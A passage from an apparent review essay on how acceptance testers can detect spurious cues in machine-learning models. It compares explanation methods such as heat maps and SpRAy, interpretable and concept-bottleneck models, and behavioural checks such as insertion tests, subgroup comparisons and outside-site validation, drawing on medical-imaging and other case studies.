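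Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. A deep neural network and an older type of model, the Fisher vector classifier, were almost equally good at finding horses, scoring 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100 on the collection's usual measure. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

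The researchers then tested whether the older classifier relied on the tag, as the maps had suggested. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's decision hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier classified it as a horse.

The best argument for explanations in acceptance testing is probably that they can be combined with insertion tests. The heat map identified the tag as a possible spurious cue, and the insertion test confirmed it. This conclusion does not depend on the map being faithful, since a misleading map would only have led to a wasted test. Faithfulness still matters, because if a map fails to highlight the tag, the tester will not know to insert it.

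### Clustering many maps

Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, raise a practical objection. Most explanation methods deal with one decision at a time, and nobody can examine the explanation of every decision by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues agree that this work is slow and costly, and they offer spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) as a remedy. It sorts the heat maps into groups, so that a person needs to look at only a few from each:

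1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 by 20 squares.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Use the pattern of links to find out whether the maps fall into distinct groups.
5. Show the groups to a person, who judges whether each reflects a sensible strategy.

The fourth step uses a result from graph theory. Let *W* be a matrix recording which maps are linked, and *D* a diagonal matrix recording how many links each map has. The matrix *L* = *D* − *W* has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group of maps. Groups in real data are usually loosely connected, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump to larger ones.

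SpRAy found four strategies that the older classifier used on horse pictures. One detected a horse and rider, another detected hurdles and other riding equipment, and two detected the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A tester would need to look at only a few examples of each strategy to notice the tag.

The result was more impressive for the deep network, which had seemed to be the sound model. Its heat maps for aeroplanes also fell into distinct groups, and one group highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Clustering therefore saved time and also found a cue that the researchers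 had missed when they earlier inspected single heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

A cue that can appear anywhere in a picture might not form a group, because SpRAy seems to group maps largely by location. The copyright tag formed two groups, apparently because it falls in a different place in upright and wide pictures. Someone also has to decide which groups are a problem. For example, a buyer who sorts photographs of showjumping may not mind a classifier that uses hurdles.

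Later work automates more of the process. *Finding and removing Clever Hans* builds on SpRAy to measure how many classes in a large dataset contain such artefacts and to reduce the model's reliance on them. Dammu and Shah train an additional model for each class to learn which features are robust, and flag images where its heat map disagrees with the original classifier's. Their method picked out tennis courts as a cue for racquets and railway tracks as a cue for trains. It flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the images in each test set, often for the same few associations. Dammu and Shah did not measure how many flags people would confirm, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They acknowledge that the additional model may mistake a spurious cue for a robust feature if the cue is very common and the data contain no counterexamples.

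### COVID-19 X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied a case closer to acceptance testing than the horse classifier, a research model that no one was about to deploy. Several groups had reported models that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. Many of the groups had trained their models on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so the models could use any difference between the sources as a cue.

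DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks in the same way. The 408 positive films came from an online collection drawn largely from figures in scientific publications, and the more than 112,000 negative films came from a single American hospital. The models did well on held-out films but lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain.

Heat maps then suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of a film, as well as arrows, image corners, the diaphragm and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to redraw negative films to resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The classifiers reliably gave the redrawn films the opposite diagnosis. The redrawn films had clearer or cloudier lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but many had also gained or lost markers.

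The researchers confirmed two of the suspected cues by altering films:

- **Side markers:** They swapped the markers of a positive and a negative film. On the negative film, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million. On the positive film, the odds fell by a factor of nearly 300.
- **Shoulders:** They moved the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners of the image, where they tend to appear in the positive films. The odds rose by a factor of about 700.

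Fewer than five in 1,000 alterations with random patches of the same size had as large an effect. These figures come from individual films, so they show that the model can react strongly to a marker but don't measure how often a marker determines the diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, partly because testing at other hospitals can also miss a spurious cue. They found that on X-rays from new hospitals, networks could still recognise the patient's sex and the direction in which the beam had passed through the body. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a model that relies on it will stay accurate at the new one, but explanations might still reveal the cue.

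However, according to an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the team suspected that the models relied on differences between the sources before it used explanations. The test on outside films supported the suspicion, and the explanations then identified particular cues. The article also quotes Janizek's warning that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of films: "Problems only become clear once you look at many images."

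### Foundation models and factory inspection

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for spurious cues in models trained without labels for a particular task. These include foundation models, which developers use as a base for many specialised systems. If a foundation model relies on a spurious cue, every system built on it may too. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, calls such a model a "single point of failure" in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*. A hospital that buys a specialised tool may not know which foundation model the tool contains.

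Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. The classifier was 88.6% accurate on a test set of 70 positive and 70 negative films. It correctly classified all 45 negative films from one source. But the other source supplied all the positive films and the remaining 25 negative ones, and the classifier diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of those 25.

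To find the cause, the researchers extended relevance propagation to pairs of images, so that it shows which regions make a model treat two images as similar. For two COVID-19 films, these regions were text printed on both. The analysis did not require the diagnoses or any record of where the films came from, and an acceptance tester may lack both.

The same method suggested that CLIP, the general image model on which PubMedCLIP is based, matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched pictures of fish by the people holding them. Kauffmann and colleagues checked these findings with new tests:

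| Model and task | Original accuracy | Changed test | Accuracy on changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | 85.0% | Logo added to every image | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, types of fish | 82.2% | Only images with people, classes rebalanced | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, types of fish | 83.1% | Only images with people, classes rebalanced | 75.6% |

These drops are modest, and the models still classified most images correctly, so a suspicious heat map can indicate a dependence that has little effect on accuracy. A buyer would need the second test to measure that effect. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text raised its accuracy on trucks with added logos to 85.0%, which is further evidence that reliance on text caused the drop.

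Kauffmann and colleagues' other example comes from factory inspection, where a system learns what normal products look like and flags anything unusual. They describe their study as the first to show that such effects are widespread in learning without labels, though *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in systems of this kind. Kauffmann's team examined a simple detector that compares each new image with its nearest neighbours among images of defect-free products. Ordinary heat maps mostly highlighted the real defects but also gave some weight to the background. The team then recalculated the explanations in terms of frequencies, which separate fine detail from broad shapes. The weight that the defects did not explain came mostly from very fine detail unrelated to them.

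This suggested that the detector would depend on how the factory's software shrank its images. When the researchers switched to a higher-quality method, which smooths out fine detail, the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images before they reached the detector restored nearly all of its performance.

### Recurring sounds

Heat maps are harder to use for sound, since a tester must listen to each highlighted moment. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes summarise the explanations in words in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (September 2026). Their method silences or masks tenth-of-a-second stretches of a recording and fits a simpler model to the changes in the classifier's output, much as LIME does. It keeps the most important tenth of the recording. Six AI models then describe the sounds in 30 such recordings for each class, and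 a language model looks for recurring concepts. The report includes a concept if at least three of the six models agree on it.

The researchers built cues into the training data by selecting recordings. For one classifier, every recording of applause also contained laughter. They trained five such classifiers, and five controls on recordings without the accompanying sound. To check whether a classifier had learned the cue, they compared its performance on test recordings with and without the cue. Each score below is the average of the classifier's accuracy on target recordings and its accuracy on other recordings.

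| Target and cue | Score with cue | Score without cue | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |

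Four classifiers had learned their cue, and the method clearly identified it in three of them. For the fourth, it reported only a "continuous sound", which a tester would have to work out by listening. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and the method correctly did not report one.

The design is stronger than the wolf experiment's because it includes control models that do not rely on the planted cue and independently checks whether each classifier uses it. The method returned no concept matching the planted cue for any of the controls. But five pairs are too few for a reliable detection rate, and the method's other outputs could mislead a tester. For the control trained on applause, it returned "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise" as well as applause. Bolaños and colleagues think that the "explosion" was a misidentified burst of clapping and that the "beep" was music cut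 off abruptly. They regard the crowd noise as a possible unplanned cue, since 21 of the 30 recordings had labels related to crowds. A tester without access to those labels would find it difficult to distinguish this possible cue from the misidentified sounds.

### What made these cues findable

A person could see or hear nearly all of these cues once something drew attention to them, and most were in a specific part of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's patches can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is everywhere. Medical images can also contain cues spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative films in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, differed in sharpness and contrast. If a model relied on sharpness, a heat map might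 highlight the ribs or the edge of the heart, and a radiologist could mistake this for sensible medical reasoning. The factory detector shows that explanations can sometimes reveal such a cue, but the researchers had to choose to express the explanation in frequencies, and a tester who doesn't suspect fine detail has little reason to do so.

The researchers also examined inputs that contained the cue. About one horse picture in five had a copyright tag, so a person looking at ten random heat maps of horses would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one tagged picture. If only one picture in 100 had a tag, the chance would fall to about 10%, and reaching 95% would take about 300 maps. Clustering makes it practical to process that many maps, but a rare cue may form too small a group to stand out. Acceptance testers may also lack images that contain the cue. The American College of Radiology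 advises sites to test on their own images, and heat maps of a hospital's films cannot highlight a tag if the hospital doesn't print tags on them.

In several studies, the researchers also knew roughly what they were looking for. Ribeiro and colleagues planted the snow, Bolaños and colleagues selected recordings to create their cues, and DeGrave and colleagues suspected the data sources from the start. The copyright tag and the aeroplane padding are better evidence for acceptance testing because no one had planted them, and the padding surprised even the researchers. They show that explanations can find an unsuspected cue. Measuring how often explanations miss one requires blinded tests, in which the experimenters don't tell the people reading the explanations about a known cue.

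## The case for accepting only models that people can read

A tester who relies on heat maps has to check both the model and the method that explains it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on a model that needs a separate explanation method. Rudin recommends that organisations instead use models people can read, because the model's own rule is then the explanation and necessarily matches how the model decides.

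### Rudin's argument

An explanation that was faithful to a model on every input would compute the same thing as the model, so people could keep the explanation and discard the model. If a model is too complicated to read, then any readable explanation of it must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

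Agreement is not enough either, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the simple model could have matched COMPAS's scores by using race even if COMPAS did not use it. An acceptance tester who reasoned as ProPublica did might wrongly conclude that a system relies on a spurious cue.

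The argument doesn't fully support Rudin's summary of it, "Explanations must be wrong". "This model outputs 'disease' when the tag is present" is a very incomplete explanation of an X-ray model, but it can be true, and that would be reason enough to reject the model. Rudin even says that an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed the cue in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model. Incompleteness matters more when an explanation reveals nothing suspicious, because it may have left out the fault.

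Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and criticises DARPA for assuming this. Rudin finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on tabular data whose columns have a clear meaning. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules predict re-arrest about as accurately on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A reviewer can see at once that the rules use sex as a factor and can object to its use.

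Rudin argues that when data are limited, many different models are usually about equally accurate. If the set of such models is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one.

Rudin suggests two possible mandates. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are. A held-out test would be a poor way to compare models under either mandate. The tag reader beats the lung reader on such a test, so even if the lung reader were readable, the tag reader's vendor could claim that no readable model matched its product.

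### Additive models and the asthma rule

The best-known example of a readable model exposing a fault comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They used an additive model, which has one curve for each feature and adds up the values that a patient gets from the curves:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β₀ + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *P* is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and *f*ⱼ is the curve for feature *x*ⱼ, such as age. The last sum covers a few pairs of features whose combination matters, such as age and cancer. A reviewer can view each pair's effect as a coloured grid. The training algorithm fits the single curves first, then ranks all pairs by how well they account for the remaining error and keeps the best.

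The data described 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. Hospitals wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model for this purpose, and neural networks were the most accurate. But a system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to send patients with asthma home would put them in danger.

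The researchers knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, but rejected them because they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler and more readable model.

Unlike a hospital tag, asthma affects pneumonia, but its link with survival depends on the treatment patients received. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that a model scores better on the test set if it learns this link. Caruana considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers but unfit to guide treatment.

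The additive model learned the same pattern, and a reviewer can see it in the graph for asthma. The vertical axis shows how much a feature adds to the risk score, and the value for patients with asthma is below zero. A doctor would recognise this as wrong. The reviewer can then delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions as a whole.

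As an invented example, suppose the baseline is −2.2, a patient's other features add 0.7, and asthma adds −0.5. The total is −2.0, which corresponds to a 12% risk of death. If the reviewer changes the value for asthma to +0.5, the total becomes −1.0 and the risk rises to 27%.

Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural networks had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-learning system had produced no rules about them. This is stronger evidence for Rudin's position than the asthma rule, since the readable model let its makers find problems they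 had not been looking for.

The model was also accurate. The table gives each model's AUC, which for the pneumonia data is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The second column is for a larger dataset, where the task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
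|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The 1990s neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, so the additive model roughly matches them. However, its scores were measured before any repair. The asthma pattern holds in the test data too, so removing it would probably lower the score slightly while making the model safer.

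Larger models are also harder to read. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, which a doctor can review in an afternoon, but the readmission model has more than 4,000. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues examined only the six graphs that contributed most to the patient's predicted risk. A tester who did the same could miss a cue that affects other patients. The graphs also show correlations, not causes, and adding or removing one feature can change the graphs of others, so a graph can look medically sensible for the wrong reason.

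### Concept bottleneck models

An additive model needs features that mean something individually, as age and blood pressure do but a single pixel of an X-ray does not. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) address this by splitting the model into two stages, so that its prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The first stage, *g*, predicts concepts that people have named from the image *x*, and the second, *f*, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the first stage predicts ten concepts, including bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the second predicts how severe the arthritis is. A radiologist can correct a predicted concept and see how the answer changes.

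Developers can train the stages independently, with the second stage learning from the true concept values. They can also train them in sequence, with the second stage learning from the first stage's predictions, or jointly, so that the stages adapt to each other. Koh and colleagues compared all three methods with a standard neural network on the X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species. They also pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing.

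| Model | Knee X-rays, typical error on a scale of 0 to 3 | Birds misclassified | Birds misclassified, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.44 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 0.42 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| In sequence | 0.42 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 0.44 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The concept models lost no accuracy on the X-rays but lost some on the birds. They relied less on the background, because a concept such as a black wing applies to several species and so appears against several backgrounds in training. But they still misclassified about half the birds when the backgrounds changed.

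One likely reason is that the first stage is still an ordinary neural network that nobody can read. If it detects "cloudy lung" partly by the hospital tag, the reviewer sees only a sensible concept. Testing the concepts on held-out films would not reveal the problem if the tag accompanies cloudy lungs in those films too. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made heat maps for the concepts in bird models and found that those for "leg color" did not highlight the leg. They caution that heat maps may be unsuited to concept models.

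### How information leaks through the concepts

A spurious cue can also affect the answer without changing how a reviewer reads the concepts. The first stage usually outputs a number, such as 0.7 for "cloudy lung", and the second stage can use small differences in it. For example, the first stage could output 0.8 for a cloudy lung on a film with a tag and 0.7 on a film without one. A reviewer would read "cloudy" both times, but the second stage could use the difference to detect the tag. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines its main form as a predicted concept *ĉ* that carries more information about the answer *y* than the true concept *c* does, or *I*(*ĉ*; *y*) > *I*(*c*; *y*).

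Margeloiu and colleagues tested whether knee models use information other than their concepts by giving each model only one concept. For one of the ten concepts, even a model that received the true value had an error of 0.80. The jointly trained model had an error of 0.44 with that concept alone, almost as low as its 0.42 with all ten, so it must have relied mostly on other information.

Joint training encourages leakage, but leakage also occurs without it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a first stage to detect handwritten fours and fives, on data that contained neither. They trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs. The true concepts were useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The first stage's probability that a digit is a four also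 reflects how closely its shape resembles a four, which helps distinguish the other digits.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example closer to a spurious cue, in which a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". It adds that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance.

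Parisini and colleagues say that developers can prevent leakage by training the stages independently and rounding each concept to yes or no. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, since they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information. Rounding also doesn't stop the first stage from using the tag to decide whether a lung is cloudy.

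### Accuracy on images and text

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on image tasks, but argues that developers can make such networks more readable without losing accuracy. Rudin cites networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and base the answer on the similarities. For instance, they might compare a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from.

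Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that concept models still involve a trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse. Some newer designs represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one and often match the accuracy of standard networks. Parisini and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra information in those lists, so the designs gain accuracy by becoming less readable. Other designs let some information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting such a model to its concepts can make it substantially less accurate.

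Another obstacle is the cost of having people label the concepts in the training data. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an alternative in which a language model proposes the concepts and an image model estimates how well each fits a picture. But *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) reports that models of this kind remain less accurate than standard image models, and that the automatic labels can be unreliable.

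There is less evidence on text. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a model that detects fraudulent emails from six concepts, such as time pressure and a request to reply. The model was 92.3% accurate, which shows that a readable second stage can work on a narrow task. The result is weak evidence about systems that write or converse, for which nobody has a comparably capable readable model.

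### Whether readable models help people spot errors

Even an accurate readable model is useful to a tester only if people notice its faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Within each group, some saw how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. The researchers chose models and apartments so that the predictions were almost always identical and only the presentation differed.

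People who could see how the two-feature model worked internally were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's predictions. Following the predictions more closely would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included apartments that the model greatly overpriced. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than a same-sized one with one bathroom. The table shows whether people who could see inside the model corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

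| Experiment | People | Difference in design | Corrected the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No difference |
| 4, without warning | 397 | People did not first guess the model's prediction | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual number of rooms | No difference |

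Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The effect of the warning supports this, because it removed the disadvantage for people who saw inside the model. But it did not give them an advantage.

Bogani and colleagues obtained somewhat better results with concept models. Across two studies, 705 participants each classified ten emails or ten photographs of sparrows, and the model was wrong on two of the ten. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. For sparrows, the difference was not significant. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did.

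These participants were deciding individual cases, mostly without expert knowledge, whereas an acceptance tester judges the whole model and has been asked to look for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were closer to the tester's position when they designed their experiments. They could see from the model's numbers that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they constructed apartments on which it would fail. They write that such detailed analysis would have been harder with a black box.

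## The case for testing behaviour instead

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the fault in their apartment price model by reading its numbers, but anyone who entered the details of a small apartment with three bathrooms would have seen an absurd price. Some researchers conclude that acceptance testers should put most of their effort into tests of this kind. Testers need to know whether a system works in the conditions where it will be used, and the most direct way to find out is to run it in those conditions or in conditions chosen to break it.

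### Validation without a mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument from medicine in 2019. Doctors learned from experience that aspirin relieves pain and lithium stabilises mood. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they have used lithium for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. But some treatments based on convincing theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

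London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful testing of whether something works is better evidence than an account of why it should. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models, without assurance that the benefits outweigh any lost accuracy, "a lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against that charge.

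As an alternative, London would have regulators limit each system to tasks for which somebody has verified its accuracy. Testers would use several datasets that reflect the range of real settings, look for conditions under which the system fails, and compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. London applies the same reasoning to the asthma rule, arguing that the model correctly predicted deaths under ordinary care and becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to make decisions it hasn't been validated for.

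Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations cannot justify single clinical decisions and that thorough validation should come first. Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher quoted in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, calls heat maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues worry in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that after-the-fact explanations give users a false impression of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding".

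These criticisms mostly concern a doctor who must decide about one patient. An acceptance tester looks for patterns across many decisions, and a heat map too unreliable for a single patient might still point to a hospital tag. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because aspirin acts on human bodies, which are much alike from one hospital to the next, while a tag may predict disease at one hospital and nowhere else. Since the tag reader scores 90% on a held-out test, validation has to include data in which the tag does not predict disease.

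### Adding a suspected cue

An insertion test creates such data artificially. Adebayo and colleagues define the score for a cue *c* and a class *j* as

*S*(*c*, *j*) = P( *f*(*x* + *c*) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ),

where *f*(*x*) is the class that the model assigns to input *x*, and *x* + *c* is the same input with the cue added. In words, the tester takes the inputs that the model does not already assign to the class, adds the cue, and measures the share that move to the class. Without that restriction, a model that answers "disease" for almost every film would get a high score whether or not it reads tags.

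Adebayo and colleagues used the score to prepare models for a blinded study of explanations. A hospital may want a stricter limit than their 0.1, because a model that scores 0.09 still changes its answer on about one film in eleven.

The tester can use films that no radiologist has labelled. Adding a tag to a film does not change whether the patient is ill, so any change in the model's answer counts against it. But the score misses smaller effects. If a tag raises the model's estimated probability of disease from 10% to 45%, the answer is still "healthy" and the film does not count towards the score. A tester who can see the probabilities should compare those too.

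Suppose a tester pastes the tag onto 300 films that the model calls healthy, and no answer changes. If the true rate of change were *p*, the chance of seeing no changes would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of insertions, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 insertions.

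The bound applies only to that tag, pasted in that way onto films like those 300. A different tag, or the same tag in another corner, needs its own test. Several films from one patient also provide less evidence than the same number from different patients. Even with a bound of 1%, up to 500 answers a year could depend on the tag at a hospital that prints it on 50,000 films a year.

### Comparing subgroups

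A tester with labelled data can also look for cases where the cue and the answer already disagree. In the earlier example, the tag reader is right on all 900 films where they agree and wrong on all 100 where they disagree, so scoring the two groups separately would expose its reliance on the tag.

Real gaps are less extreme but can be large. *UNMASK* reports that a model trained to recognise toxic online comments was 92.6% accurate on average. The researchers divided the comments into 16 groups, by whether they were toxic and which of eight identities they mentioned, and found that accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%. Retraining the model's last layer on balanced groups raised accuracy in that group to 71.8% and lowered the average to 91.0%. In medicine, the review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites chest X-ray studies in which the share of ill patients whom a model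 detected differed by more than 28 percentage points between racial groups.

Such a gap does not prove that the model relies on a cue, because one group may be harder to diagnose. If technicians tag films from very sick patients more often, the untagged ill patients will have milder disease, and even a lung reader will miss more of them. An insertion test can help determine whether the model relies on the tag. The groups that matter most are also often small. If the lung reader gets 85% of 50 films right, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

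### Testing at an outside hospital

Data from another source can break the link between a cue and the answer even if nobody has identified the cue. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

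Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues scored the network on each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A tester could therefore have found much of the problem by comparing subgroups, before obtaining any films from Indiana.

To check that the network was exploiting this difference, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital. They then trained a network on each group.

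| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, held-out films | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a film's origin predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the network did better on held-out films and worse on films from Indiana. This is much stronger evidence of reliance on a spurious cue than a single drop in performance at a new site, because the researchers varied only how strongly origin predicted diagnosis.

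A test on outside data can still miss a spurious cue. Indiana supplied only 39 films with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the first network's AUC there ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at a single hospital also scored slightly lower in Indiana than at their own hospital, but the researchers had too few cases to distinguish those drops from chance.

Some cues also predict the diagnosis at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model could learn to rely on the tube. It would remain accurate on any hospital's past films but might miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Zech and colleagues warn that such models "may even generalize well" and still have little clinical use. London's prospective trials would be more likely to catch this, though they cost far more than a test on stored films.

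### Auditing a dataset for suspects

Insertion tests and subgroup comparisons both require testers to suspect a particular cue first. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool that searches a dataset's own records for possible spurious cues. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed it and hope that regulators and healthcare organisations will use it as well as developers, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

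The idea is that an attribute, such as the clinic or the type of camera, is a risk only if it is both useful and detectable. It must help to predict the answer, and a model must be able to recover it from the input. The audit has four steps:

1. Measure the attribute's utility as the mutual information MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*), which is how much knowing the attribute *A* reduces uncertainty about the answer *Y*.
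2. Train a separate model to predict the attribute from the input. Rotate which part of the data is held back, until every example has a prediction *Â* from a model that did not train on it.
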